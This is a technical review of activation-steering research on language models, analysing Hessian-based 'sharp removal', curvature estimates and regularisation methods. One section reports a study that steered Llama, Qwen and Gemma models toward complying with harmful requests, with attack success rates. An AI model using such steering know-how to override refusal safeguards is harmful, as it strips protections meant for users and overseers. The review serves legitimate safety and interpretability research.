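The *steep* directions, which the paper calls sharp, are the eigenvectors of H with the largest absolute eigenvalues, and the *flat* directions are those with the smallest.

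The chain rule splits H into two parts:

H = λ² × average of [ JᵀSJ + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ) ∇²zⱼ ].

Here J is the Jacobian of the logits, ℓ is the loss on one prompt, zⱼ is the logit of token j, and ∇²zⱼ is the matrix of that logit's second derivatives with respect to the activation. S = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of token probabilities.

The first part, the *Gauss–Newton term*, measures how strongly the model's predictions change along a direction u, regardless of which token is the target. It equals the variance of the logit changes Ju, with each token weighted by its probability, so it is never negative. The second part comes from the curvature of the later layers and can have either sign.

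A direction can have high gain but low curvature. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the difference between their logits rises by 10 per unit step along u. At λ = 1, the curvature is 100p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the target. This is 25 when p = 0.5 and 0.99 when p = 0.99. A high-gain direction can therefore have low measured curvature because the model is confident on the prompts used for the measurement.

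### Estimating and subtracting the steep part

Computing all of H would take thousands of gradient evaluations. Azizi and colleagues instead use *Lanczos iteration*, which only needs products of H with a vector. They approximate each product from two gradients:

Hu ≈ [∇L(v + δu) − ∇L(v − δu)] / (2δ), with δ = 0.01.

Each Lanczos step multiplies the latest vector by H and makes the result perpendicular to all earlier vectors. After 40 steps, restricting H to the span of these vectors gives a 40-by-40 matrix, whose eigenvalues and eigenvectors approximate some of H's. The procedure uses 12 prompts and takes about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU.

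The correction, *sharp removal*, subtracts the vector's components along the 15 steepest directions e₁ to e₁₅:

v − (e₁·v)e₁ − … − (e₁₅·v)e₁₅.

Let ε be the share of the vector's squared length that lies along these directions. The corrected vector has √(1 − ε) times the original length, and its cosine similarity with the original is also √(1 − ε). Azizi and colleagues report values of ε between 1 and 5%. To second order, the loss changes by at most

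‖Pg‖ √ε ‖v‖ + ½|γ₁| ε ‖v‖²,

where P projects onto the 15 steep directions and γ₁ is the eigenvalue of largest magnitude. This bound covers only the first token of the answer.

The correction also lowers the upper limit on curvature along the vector itself, |vᵀHv|/‖v‖², from |γ₁| to |γ₁₆|. The median fourfold fall in curvature that Azizi and colleagues report is the ratio of these two limits, not a measured reduction. In some conditions the ratio was as low as 1.7.

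Suppose γ₁ = 4 and γ₁₆ = 1, and 5% of the squared length lies along the steepest direction. If the rest of the vector has a curvature of 1, the correction lowers the total only from 1.15 to 1. If the rest has a curvature of 0.001, the total falls about 200-fold. The total could also rise if the steep direction has negative curvature that offsets the curvature of the rest.

### Steep, flat and random directions at the first token

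Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct at three layers each. They steered toward positive sentiment, honest disagreement with misconceptions (the opposite of sycophancy), respectful replies to provocation, and refusal of harmful requests, for a total of 36 conditions. For each task, they built the vector from 20 contrastive pairs, estimated the Hessian on 12 other prompts, and tested on 100 more.

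They projected the steering vector onto the 15 steep directions, rescaled the result to full length, and added it at ten strengths from 0.25 to 5. They did the same for the flat directions. Δ is the probability of the target token minus that of an opposite token, and the anti-steering rate is the share of inputs on which Δ was negative. The ranges in the table below cover the three layers, and the last column gives the layer where the flat directions did best.

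| Model | Task | Condition number of H | Anti-steering, steep | Anti-steering, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Sentiment | 50–70 | 69–77% | 0% |
| Qwen | Sycophancy | 71–250 | 53–96% | 50% |
| Qwen | Toxicity | 51–148 | 69–100% | 36% |
| Qwen | Refusal | 143–673 | 97–99% | 71% |
| Llama | Sentiment | 58–1,279 | 76–88% | 50% |
| Llama | Sycophancy | 372–3,727 | 99–100% | 25% |
| Llama | Toxicity | 88–504 | 90–97% | 63% |
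| Llama | Refusal | 462–1,990 | 100% | 31% |
| Mistral | Sentiment | 75–880 | 60–75% | 47% |
| Mistral | Sycophancy | 121–220 | 76–88% | 59% |
| Mistral | Toxicity | 358–1,242 | 80–89% | 66% |
| Mistral | Refusal | 253–320 | 61–72% | 25% |

The anti-steering rate along steep directions exceeded 50% in every condition, but it did not closely follow the condition number. The rate was 100% for toxicity at layer 22 of Qwen, where the condition number was only 51, and 60% for sentiment at layer 21 of Mistral, where the condition number was 880.

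Random directions also had high rates, between 60 and 86% in most conditions. Of the 36 rates for steep directions, 18 were within that range, one was below it and 17 were above. Steep directions had clearly higher rates than random ones for refusal in Qwen and for most tasks in Llama, but the two were barely distinguishable in Mistral.

Such high rates for random directions are surprising. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested three random vectors of the same length as its steering vectors. At moderate strength, the model refused 29 or 30 of the 30 requests it had originally refused, compared with 6 to 12 under the steering vectors. One of the random vectors disrupted many refusals, but only at a strength that made the edit longer than the activation.

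The definition of Δ may explain the difference. Azizi and colleagues call Δ a shift in probability, but their formula does not subtract the value measured without steering. If they used the formula as written, an input can count as anti-steering whenever the unsteered model already prefers the opposite token, even if the vector had no effect or helped slightly.

The same ambiguity affects the flat directions, which the paper places in the approximate null space of J. For toxicity at layer 20 of Llama, Δ averaged 0.390 with the flat vector and −0.010 with the uncorrected one. If Δ is a change, the flat vector had a large effect and cannot lie near the null space. But if Δ is only the final difference, 0.390 might be close to the unsteered value, and the flat vector might have done almost nothing. Flat directions did better than random ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, by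 margins of 0.14 to 0.79, so at least one of the two kinds must have had an effect.

Rescaling can turn a weak response into a strong one here too. Fifteen directions chosen without regard to the vector would hold about 0.4% of its squared length in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, so restoring the component in those directions to the vector's full length multiplies it by about 15.

### Steep directions and high-variance directions

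Azizi and colleagues also checked whether the steep directions are those along which activations vary most. For sentiment at layer 21 of Qwen, they found the top 15 principal directions of activations from 2,000 Wikipedia passages. They compared the subspace spanned by these directions with the 15-dimensional steep subspace, using the cosines of the angles between them, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The cosines averaged 0.077, which is close to the average of about 0.055 expected by chance for two random subspaces of this size.

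Removing the high-variance directions from the steering vector also gave a worse result (Δ = −0.021) than removing the steep ones (Δ = 0.006). The paper concludes that the two kinds of direction are distinct in general, but it gives the full comparison for only this condition. Ostrow and colleagues, however, found some overlap between high variance and high gain. The results are compatible because gain and curvature are different quantities and the two studies used different models and layers.

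The steep directions also depend on the behavioural loss. For sycophancy at layer 14 of Llama, Azizi and colleagues replaced the single target token with groups of six to eight tokens for each side. The new steep subspace had an average cosine of 0.61 with the old one, which is far above chance but too low to support the view that the steep directions are a fixed property of the network. The correction worked about equally well with either loss (honesty scores of 0.83 and 0.85).

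### Effects on generated text

For the main test, Azizi and colleagues generated 50 answers of 80 to 150 tokens in each of 25 conditions across sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. Removing the sharp directions worked better than using the uncorrected vector in all 25. For sentiment at layer 13 of Mistral, for example, it raised the score from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The largest effects were on refusal of harmful requests, at a steering strength of 5:

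| Model and scoring method | No steering | Uncorrected vector | After sharp removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, keywords | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama, keywords | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |
| Mistral layer 12, language-model judge | 52% | 68% | 88% |

Keyword matching missed refusals with unusual wording, so it gave Mistral a refusal rate of only 12% without steering. Sharp removal raised that rate to between 36% and 62%. The second judge confirmed the order of the three conditions.

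For sycophancy, the uncorrected vector made answers less honest than no steering did, so outscoring it is a weak test of the correction. At layer 14 of Llama, removing five directions gave the best honesty score, 0.765, which only matched the unsteered model. Removing 25 gave 0.698, worse than the uncorrected vector. Still, the advantage over the uncorrected vector seems real, because it appeared in all ten sycophancy conditions when Azizi and colleagues repeated them with 200 prompts, with gains of 0.011 to 0.089.

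At layer 10 of Qwen, removing only the direction in which behaviour changed most steeply raised the refusal rate from 44% to 90%.

The correction also reduced how far steering moved the model's predictions. Azizi and colleagues measured this by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In Llama, at a steering strength of 3, the uncorrected vector produced a divergence of about 19 nats, and sharp removal reduced it by a factor of 3 to 4.

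They also found a divergence of about 19 nats when steering with the steep part alone, and concluded that this part, which makes up 2.6% of the vector's squared length, causes essentially all of the disturbance. But they had rescaled the steep part to full length, making it about six times longer than in the original vector. The reduction in divergence after removing the steep part is better evidence because it involves no rescaling.

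### Whether the uncorrected vector has the wrong sign

Azizi and colleagues argue that some mean-difference vectors point the wrong way because steep directions pick up superficial features of the prompts. They tested whether flipping the sign of the refusal vectors would be enough to fix this. At layer 10 of Qwen, the refusal rate was 44% with the original vector, 68% with the flipped one and 98% after sharp removal. At layer 14 of Llama, flipping raised the rate from 24% to 38%. Sharp removal beat flipping in all four refusal conditions tested, by 23 to 38 percentage points, and in 8 of 10 sycophancy conditions.

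These figures suggest disruption more than a wrong sign. Steering with either sign lowered the refusal rate, which was 78% in Qwen and 62% in Llama without steering. The average of the two signs was 22 points below the unsteered rate in Qwen and 31 points below it in Llama. The choice of sign moved the rate by only 12 points either side of that average in Qwen, and 7 in Llama. A large second-order term would produce this pattern, since it does not depend on the sign of the step, but so would any edit that is too strong.

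A test on harmless requests suggests that the uncorrected vector was applied too strongly. At layer 10 of Qwen and a strength of 1, it raised wrongful refusals from 4% to 16%, so it was pushing the model toward refusal, as intended. At a strength of 2, the model fully refused 53% of harmless requests, compared with 6% after sharp removal. Subtracting the vector at a strength of 3 weakened refusal, which also suggests that its sign was right.

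The main comparison uses the same strength for both vectors, so it does not show that sharp removal works better than using the original vector at a lower strength. For small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of the strength, so roughly halving the strength would reduce it about as much as sharp removal did in Llama. In a separate comparison at layer 10 of Qwen, the uncorrected vector reached a refusal rate of 92%, and sharp removal raised it to 100%. The uncorrected vector reached 44% in the main test, and Azizi and colleagues do not explain the gap.

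Another useful control would subtract a random part of the vector with the same length as the steep part. Removing the steep part shortens the vector by less than 3%, so the lost length alone cannot explain the gains. This control would test how much of the gains depends on choosing the steep directions.

### What 40 Lanczos steps can measure

Lanczos iteration does not find the 40 largest eigenvalues in order. In *Deep Curvature Suite*, Granziol, Wan and Garipov (2019) ran 30 steps on a random matrix with 10,000 rows and got estimates spread from the most negative eigenvalue to the most positive. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) explains that the estimates at the ends of the spectrum converge at rates that depend on the gaps between eigenvalues.

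The steep directions are therefore easier to estimate. At layer 10 of Qwen, the share of the refusal vector along them was 4.61% after 40 steps and settled at 4.78% after 60. This supports the correction itself. However, the paper elsewhere reports the same share as 0.98% and does not explain the difference.

The estimates of the flat directions are much less certain. Each estimate in the interior of the spectrum represents a group of eigenvalues, and its vector is a mixture of their eigenvectors. That vector can have almost no net curvature because positive and negative contributions cancel. Forty steps also cover only 40 of the 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, so the flattest vectors found may not be close to the flattest directions of H.

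*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb, drawn from work on Hessians with respect to a model's weights, that m steps of Lanczos resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. For 40 steps the limit is 1/1,600, but it rises to about 1/400 when H also has negative eigenvalues, because the effective number of steps is then roughly half. Twelve of the 36 reported condition numbers exceed 400.

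The condition numbers therefore depend on the solver. In the convergence test at layer 10 of Qwen, the condition number rose from 766 with 20 steps to 1,488 with 80, and it would probably keep rising with more steps. The main results give 673 for the same task and layer with 40 steps, which is lower than the 20-step value in the convergence test. The reported values, which range from 50 to 3,727, support the claim that curvature varies greatly between directions, but they do not measure the true condition number.

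A direction can also be flat because the two parts of H nearly cancel, so flat directions need not lie near the null space of J. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) separated the corresponding parts of the Hessian for an image classifier's weights. The few large eigenvalues came from the Gauss–Newton term, but most of the small ones came from the other term. If steering Hessians behave similarly, we can infer little about J from their flat directions.

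### Why the condition number cannot explain failure at high strength

Under the formula for H, raising the steering strength from 1 to 5 multiplies every eigenvalue by 25. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, stays the same, so it cannot explain why a vector works at a strength of 1 and fails at 5.

The size of the curvature can limit the useful range of steering strengths. Suppose steering at strength λ brings a first-order benefit of λ and a second-order harm of 0.1λ². The net benefit peaks at a strength of 5 and disappears at 10. Halving the curvature in every direction doubles both strengths without changing any condition number. If most of the harm comes from steep directions and most of the benefit from other directions, removing the steep ones also widens the useful range.

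The factor of 25 also depends on J and the token probabilities staying fixed, but both change as the edit moves the activation. Azizi and colleagues measured the Hessian at a strength of 1 and tested generation at 3 and 5. They acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate at those larger strengths.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, give a reason to doubt that local curvature predicts the effects of large edits. They moved activations along circles, keeping the activations' length constant, and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. The output changed slowly near activations from real text and quickly at barriers between them. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) also describes models as robust to small changes around real activations, and says that how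 robust they are depends on the direction of the change.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals fell on one side of such a barrier and those from compliant answers on the other. Pushing the activation across the barrier at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. A second derivative measured before the barrier may not reveal it. Finlayson and colleagues instead adjusted the strength for each input so that the activation landed in the target region. When steering from English to Chinese, this reduced non-Chinese tokens by 19% compared with a fixed strength.

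### Other measures of curvature

No independent group appears to have repeated the sharp-removal experiments, and Azizi and colleagues plan to release their code only when the paper is accepted. The closest independent evidence comes from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, who use the Gauss–Newton term alone. Call it G. To second order, an edit d changes the model's predictions by a KL divergence of ½dᵀGd. Let q be the gradient of a concept score with respect to the activation. Among all edits that raise the score by a given amount, the one that disturbs the predictions least points along

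(G + rI)⁻¹q,

where r is a small ridge constant. The inverse gives steep directions less weight, whereas sharp removal gives 15 of them none and leaves the rest unchanged.

In GPT-2 Small, where Wang and colleagues could compute G exactly, its condition number was between 49 and 95 million. In two models with 8 billion parameters, they could examine only the 50 leading directions and found values from 2,900 to 120,000. These figures also suggest that 40 Lanczos steps miss most of the range.

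To compare the methods at equal strength, they adjusted each one until it changed the concept by the same amount, then measured the KL divergence among unrelated tokens. Replacing G with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature, raised this divergence by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. The last two figures cover early and middle layers. In the deepest layers tested, the difference was no longer significant.

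Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to lower condition numbers in deep layers. In Llama, however, the condition number was almost the same at layer 16 (4,000), where accounting for curvature helped, and layer 24 (3,900). They point out that how the concept's gradient is spread over steep and flat directions also matters. Their tests covered only three verb forms, such as "run" and "runs", and only the next token. The results support the idea that avoiding steep directions reduces side effects, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether those directions reverse behaviour.

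In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same measure just before the output layer, where the Jacobian is the unembedding matrix. They optimise a separate steering vector for each token position to increase a reward, and penalise the variance of the logit changes that the vectors cause. They prove that, for small edits and answers of a fixed length, the gradient of this penalty matches to first order the gradient of the KL divergence over the whole answer. Their method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task.

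*Curveball Steering* (2026) uses "curvature" in a different sense, to mean the bending of the surface on which activations lie. Measuring this bending does not require a loss.

Steering may instead be unreliable because of the training data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering works more reliably when the positive and negative examples are well separated along the steering vector. Azizi and colleagues do not report this separation for their vectors. They did examine a refusal direction built by another method, which had about half as much of its squared length along steep directions and reached a 100% refusal rate without correction. They examined only one such direction in each of two models, so the smaller steep share could have caused the 100% refusal rate, or a cleaner choice of examples could have caused both.

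## Choosing a regularisation method and its strength

Several of the edits described so far divide by variances or curvatures that can be close to zero. Adding a ridge constant is one way to control this, and the alternatives behave similarly at comparable strengths. The choice among them matters less than how strongly to regularise and what the edit should avoid. Published methods contradict each other on what to avoid.

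### Filters on singular values

Along a principal direction with variance σ², a least-squares probe has the weight covariance/σ², where the covariance is between the coordinate and the target. Here σ is also a singular value of the centred data matrix, divided by √n. Most regularisation methods multiply this weight by a *filter factor* φ, where 1 keeps the weight and 0 discards it:

- *Truncation* sets φ to 1 if σ² reaches a threshold and to 0 if it does not.
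- *Ridge* uses φ = σ²/(σ² + λ). In this formula λ is the ridge constant, not a steering strength, and it corresponds to λ/n in the earlier formula for a single weight.
- *Early stopping* fits the probe by gradient descent from zero and halts after t steps. With step size η, each step closes a share ησ² of the remaining gap to the least-squares weight, so φ = 1 − (1 − ησ²)ᵗ. This is roughly ridge with λ = 1/(ηt).
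- *Covariance shrinkage* replaces the covariance matrix C with (1 − a)C + amI, where m is the average variance and a is a weight between 0 and 1. Then φ = σ²/((1 − a)σ² + am).

Shrinkage is equivalent to ridge with λ = am/(1 − a), except that it also multiplies the vector by 1/(1 − a), which makes the vector longer but doesn't change its direction.

The table shows the results of applying all four methods to activations with variances of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.001 along their principal directions. The settings make the methods about equally strong.

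| Method | Variance 10 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.1 | Variance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncation below 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.667 | 0.020 |
| 200 gradient steps of size 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.020 |
| Shrinkage, a = 0.0176 | 1.013 | 0.970 | 0.680 | 0.020 |

With 140 examples and a target with variance 1, chance would typically give the weakest direction a weight of 2.67. Truncation removes this weight, and the other methods reduce it to about 0.05.

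The methods differ most on the third direction. If it carries real signal, ridge discards a third of the true weight and early stopping discards 13%, while truncation keeps it all. But truncation is the least stable. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.11 would delete the third direction, and if its variance lay near the threshold, a slightly different sample could also cause it to be deleted.

### Shrinkage weights computed from the data

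An attraction of covariance shrinkage is that formulas exist for the weight a. The *Ledoit–Wolf* method estimates how noisy the sample covariance is from the scatter of the individual examples. It then chooses the weight that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. *Oracle approximating shrinkage* (OAS) has the same aim but assumes normally distributed data, which leads to a formula that uses only the sample covariance S, the number of dimensions d and the number of examples n:

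a = [(1 − 2/d) tr(S²) + tr(S)²] / [(n + 1 − 2/d)(tr(S²) − tr(S)²/d)],

capped at 1. Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the spectrum in the table, OAS gives 0.0176 with 140 examples, which is the weight used there, and 0.00025 with 10,000. The equivalent ridge constant falls from 0.05 to 0.0007. If activations have heavier tails than a normal distribution, OAS will underestimate the noise and shrink too little.

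Neither formula uses the concept labels, the steering vector or the model's output. Both are designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, rather than its inverse. An error of 0.001 adds very little to the squared error of a matrix whose largest variance is 10, but it can double the smallest variance in the table and halve the corresponding entry of the inverse.

Other versions of shrinkage change the rule or the target. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses a nonlinear version of Ledoit–Wolf that adjusts each eigenvalue separately. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (Jiang, So and colleagues, 2025) shrinks toward the diagonal of the covariance matrix instead of a multiple of the identity. This weakens correlations between entries but leaves each entry's variance unchanged.

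Shrinking toward the diagonal therefore cannot help when individual entries have tiny variances. In the earlier example of two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 0.01, it leaves the condition number at 10,000. Shrinking 1% of the way toward a multiple of the identity lowers the condition number to 195.

### Conceptors

A *conceptor* is a matrix that summarises a set of activations and can then filter new ones. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, collect activations from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Let R be the average of hhᵀ over these activations. The conceptor is the matrix C that best reconstructs the activations, with a penalty of α⁻² on the squared size of its entries:

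C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹.

The matrix C has an eigenvalue r/(r + α⁻²) for each eigenvalue r of R. This is the ridge filter with λ = α⁻². The parameter α is the *aperture*, and a smaller aperture means stronger regularisation. The edited activation is βCh, where β is a rescaling factor.

A conceptor applies the same filter as a ridge probe but does not then divide by the variance. Its eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1, so before rescaling it cannot lengthen any vector, however badly conditioned R is. Regularisation reduces noise in a probe, but in a conceptor it also produces the edit. If R is invertible, an unregularised conceptor is the identity matrix and only rescales the activation.

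Postmus and Abreu tested steering directly on two older models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. They compared conceptors with adding the task's average activation, with or without first subtracting a general average from it. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy with each method at that method's best layer and settings.

| Task | Added vector | Added vector, centred | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
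| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| Capitalise a word | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% |

The gains are large, but the conceptor had two settings to tune, α and β, while the added vector had one. The conceptor also scales each activation's own components, so it keeps some information about the input word that a fixed shift does not use. The experiment cannot separate that advantage from the effect of regularisation. An aperture of 0.1 was the best or within 10% of the best throughout. This corresponds to λ = 100, but whether that is a strong penalty depends on the size of the activations.

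### Raw and regularised inverses on real activations

The clearest measurement of how much a raw inverse can hurt performance comes from a detector of harmful prompts. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) compute a Fisher discriminant at every layer of a language model. They project the last token's activation onto it and classify the prompt from seven numbers that summarise how the projection changes across layers. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall.

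| How they inverted the covariance | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | With 100 training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inverse | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Variances only, no correlations | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |

With the raw inverse, the score on Llama was 61.3, well below the 77.2 obtained in a separate comparison by replacing the discriminants with random directions. Any reasonable regularisation recovered the loss, and ridge and Ledoit–Wolf differed by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Mohammad and Bayazıt write that Ledoit–Wolf has a particular advantage with little data, but in their own results the fixed ridge did better with 100 samples.

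Mean differences, which don't require inverting the covariance, scored 85.8 on Llama and 88.5 on OLMo2. Inverting the covariance well improved on these scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, while inverting it badly lowered them by about 25 points. These figures measure only detection, and Mohammad and Bayazıt did not steer with the directions.

Holstege and colleagues found that a raw inverse is not always harmful. They whitened activations before fitting probes that must ignore a misleading cue, such as the background in photographs of birds. In simulations with 1,000 examples, whitening with the raw covariance did badly when there were also about 1,000 noise dimensions. It worked with far fewer dimensions, because the covariance was then well estimated, and with far more, because the pseudoinverse then spread the noise over many directions with small weights.

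Adding data can therefore make an unregularised inverse worse before it makes it better. For activations with 4,096 entries, the inverse is worst at around 4,000 samples.

On three real benchmarks, two with images and one with text, raw whitening and whitening with nonlinear shrinkage did not differ significantly. The text benchmark had more than 200,000 training examples for a BERT model with 768 dimensions, so shrinkage had little noise to suppress. This study, too, tested only classification.

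It also identifies a drawback of ridge regularisation. The penalty favours the directions that vary most in the data, and the misleading cue may be one of them. On the bird photographs, whitening raised accuracy in the worst-affected group by 13.5 percentage points. Whitening gave no significant gain on the text benchmark, perhaps because the cue there, negation words, was not a high-variance feature.

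After whitening, every direction has variance 1, so a ridge penalty multiplies every least-squares weight by the same factor, 1/(1 + λ). This shortens the probe without changing its direction, so the noise along directions that originally had low variance remains. Controlling that noise requires regularising the covariance before using it to whiten.

For steering, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) avoids the inverse. For each concept, the method computes the scatter matrix of the activations around a common centre, the mean of all the concept means. It then subtracts r times the average scatter matrix of the other concepts from the target concept's scatter matrix. It keeps the k leading eigenvectors of the result and projects the target's displacement from the common centre onto them. This is truncation, but it ranks directions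 by how much more the target varies along them than the other concepts do.

The projection was tested on three language models. On AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2, adding it to ordinary mean differences raised scores by 0.28 to 0.36. In another test, about 90% of the examples were deliberately drawn from one topic. Projection reduced the vector's cosine similarity with that topic's direction from 0.85 to 0.07, and the drop in its score from 46% to 12%.

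These are good steering results, but they concern a systematic confound rather than amplified noise, and the comparison involves no raw inverse. Emneby and colleagues' comparison of least-squares and ridge probes is still the most direct evidence that regularising an inverse improves steering. Xenos and colleagues also warn that their scatter matrices can become ill-conditioned with very little data. The leading eigenvectors, and therefore the subspace, may then change from sample to sample.

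### What an edit should avoid

Regularisation can also determine how an edit reaches its target. Suppose an edit u must raise the activation's component along d by a fixed amount c, so that dᵀu = c. Many edits satisfy this, and a penalty selects one of them. The methods disagree about which movements to penalise:

- COAST (collateral-damage minimising activation steering) penalises movement along high-variance directions, on the grounds that the model uses them for other things.
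- Methods based on *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance in standard deviations, penalise movement along low-variance directions. Activations there soon leave the range that the network normally processes.
- Methods based on the Jacobian penalise movement along high-gain directions, because it changes the output most.

All three minimise uᵀMu for some matrix M. To find the minimum subject to dᵀu = c, set the derivative of uᵀMu − 2ν(dᵀu − c) to zero, where ν is a multiplier. This gives Mu = νd, so u = νM⁻¹d, and the constraint determines ν:

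u = c M⁻¹d / (dᵀM⁻¹d).

Penalising movement along high-variance directions means setting M to the covariance matrix Σ, which gives u ∝ Σ⁻¹d. If d is the mean difference, u has the same direction as the least-squares probe. This penalty, meant to reduce side effects, therefore reintroduces the ill-conditioned inverse and its sensitivity to noise.

The two-entry example, with Σ = diag(100, 0.01), d = (1, 0.01) and c = 1, gives an idea of the scale:

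| Penalised movement | Edit | Length | uᵀΣu | Mahalanobis length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-variance (M = Σ) | (0.5, 50) | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| All directions equally (M = I) | (1.0, 0.01) | 1.0 | 100 | 0.14 |
| Low-variance (M = Σ⁻¹) | (1.0, 0.000001) | 1.0 | 100 | 0.10 |

The first edit halves the high-variance penalty by moving 500 standard deviations along the weak direction. The Mahalanobis penalty gives u ∝ Σd, which can be computed without inverting Σ, although computing the Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse.

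A Jacobian penalty uses M = JᵀJ, which also needs regularising because its smallest eigenvalues can be extremely close to zero. Wang and colleagues' method does this with a ridge constant. Sharp removal truncates instead, which avoids the inverse.

There are reasonable arguments for all three penalties. Emneby and colleagues found low-variance directions that don't affect the output, which suggests that moving along them is harmless, at least for short edits, but also that an edit made mostly of such movement may achieve nothing. Guda found that the low-variance remainder of the activation is necessary for generation, so large movements there may do harm.

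Variance is only a proxy. If the concern is that the edit will change the output on unrelated inputs, the gain on those inputs measures this directly, though it requires computing products with the Jacobian. The gain describes only small changes, so it would not reveal a barrier further along the edit, but a Mahalanobis limit at least stops the activation from moving far outside its usual distribution.

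### How COAST limits the edit

COAST escapes the 50-unit edit by fixing the length of the result. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, scale the activation h and the target direction d to length 1. They then look for a new activation x that minimises

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and dᵀx = c.

They then restore the activation's original length. Their Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations h on ordinary text, without subtracting the mean, so it also penalises movement along the average activation. They define collateral damage as the average squared change in the activation's alignment with other features, and use Σ as a practical substitute for a list of those features.

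Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the edit cannot grow without limit. Setting the derivative to zero with one multiplier for each constraint, μ for the length and ν for the alignment, gives

(Σ + μI)x = Σh − νd.

The multiplier μ appears in the same place as the constant in ridge regression. When μ is positive, it has the same stabilising effect, but its value comes from the length constraint rather than from tuning. In practice, COAST takes a limited number of gradient steps from a simple starting point, which has some of the effect of early stopping.

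The starting point is *Slerp* (spherical linear interpolation), which rotates h toward d in the plane containing both until h reaches the required alignment. Slerp has the same length constraint as COAST but ignores the covariance, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the high-variance penalty.

Nguyen and colleagues steered four models toward complying with harmful requests. They measured the attack success rate and the accuracy on six small benchmarks of 100 questions each. COAST was up to 20% more accurate than ordinary vector addition at the same success rate. Against Slerp, averaged over all steering intensities, the differences were small:

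| Model | Attack success, Slerp | Attack success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67% | 52.13% | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68% | 54.76% | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64% | 6.93% | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28% | 19.48% | 71.88% | 72.17% |

The accuracies differ by at most 0.33 percentage points, and the gain in attack success exceeds half a point only on Llama-3.2-3B. Most of COAST's advantage over vector addition therefore seems to come from preserving the activation's length, and little from avoiding high-variance directions. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the cases where Slerp does better to step sizes that were too large, and suggest finer tuning.

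They also report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between collateral damage and accuracy across different steering strengths in Qwen2.5-14B. Stronger steering both moves the activation further and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the edit's size would correlate with accuracy. A better test would hold the size fixed and vary only the direction.

### Keeping activations within their usual range

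*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adjusts only the steering strength and keeps the mean-difference vector as the direction. At each token, it uses the largest strength that leaves the activation within a set Mahalanobis distance of examples that show the target behaviour. This distance is set so that 95% of those examples fall within it.

The squared distance is a quadratic function of the strength, so a formula gives the solution without a search. The activation moves along a line that usually enters the permitted ellipsoid at one strength and leaves it at another, and the method uses the strength at which it leaves. If the line misses the ellipsoid, the method uses the strength that comes closest.

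Before computing the distance, Vogels and colleagues reduce the activations to the leading principal components that retain 40% of the variance, which makes the covariance easy to invert. In their tests on Gemma-2-2B, retaining 30 to 42% worked best. They attribute the decline in performance above 42% to distances becoming unreliable in many dimensions, an effect that a noisy inverse covariance would produce.

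Truncation also removes the low-variance directions that a Mahalanobis limit is supposed to protect, so the edit can move any distance along them without changing the measured distance. The method as tested therefore limits movement only along high-variance directions, much as COAST does, but it allows a few standard deviations of movement instead of penalising all movement.

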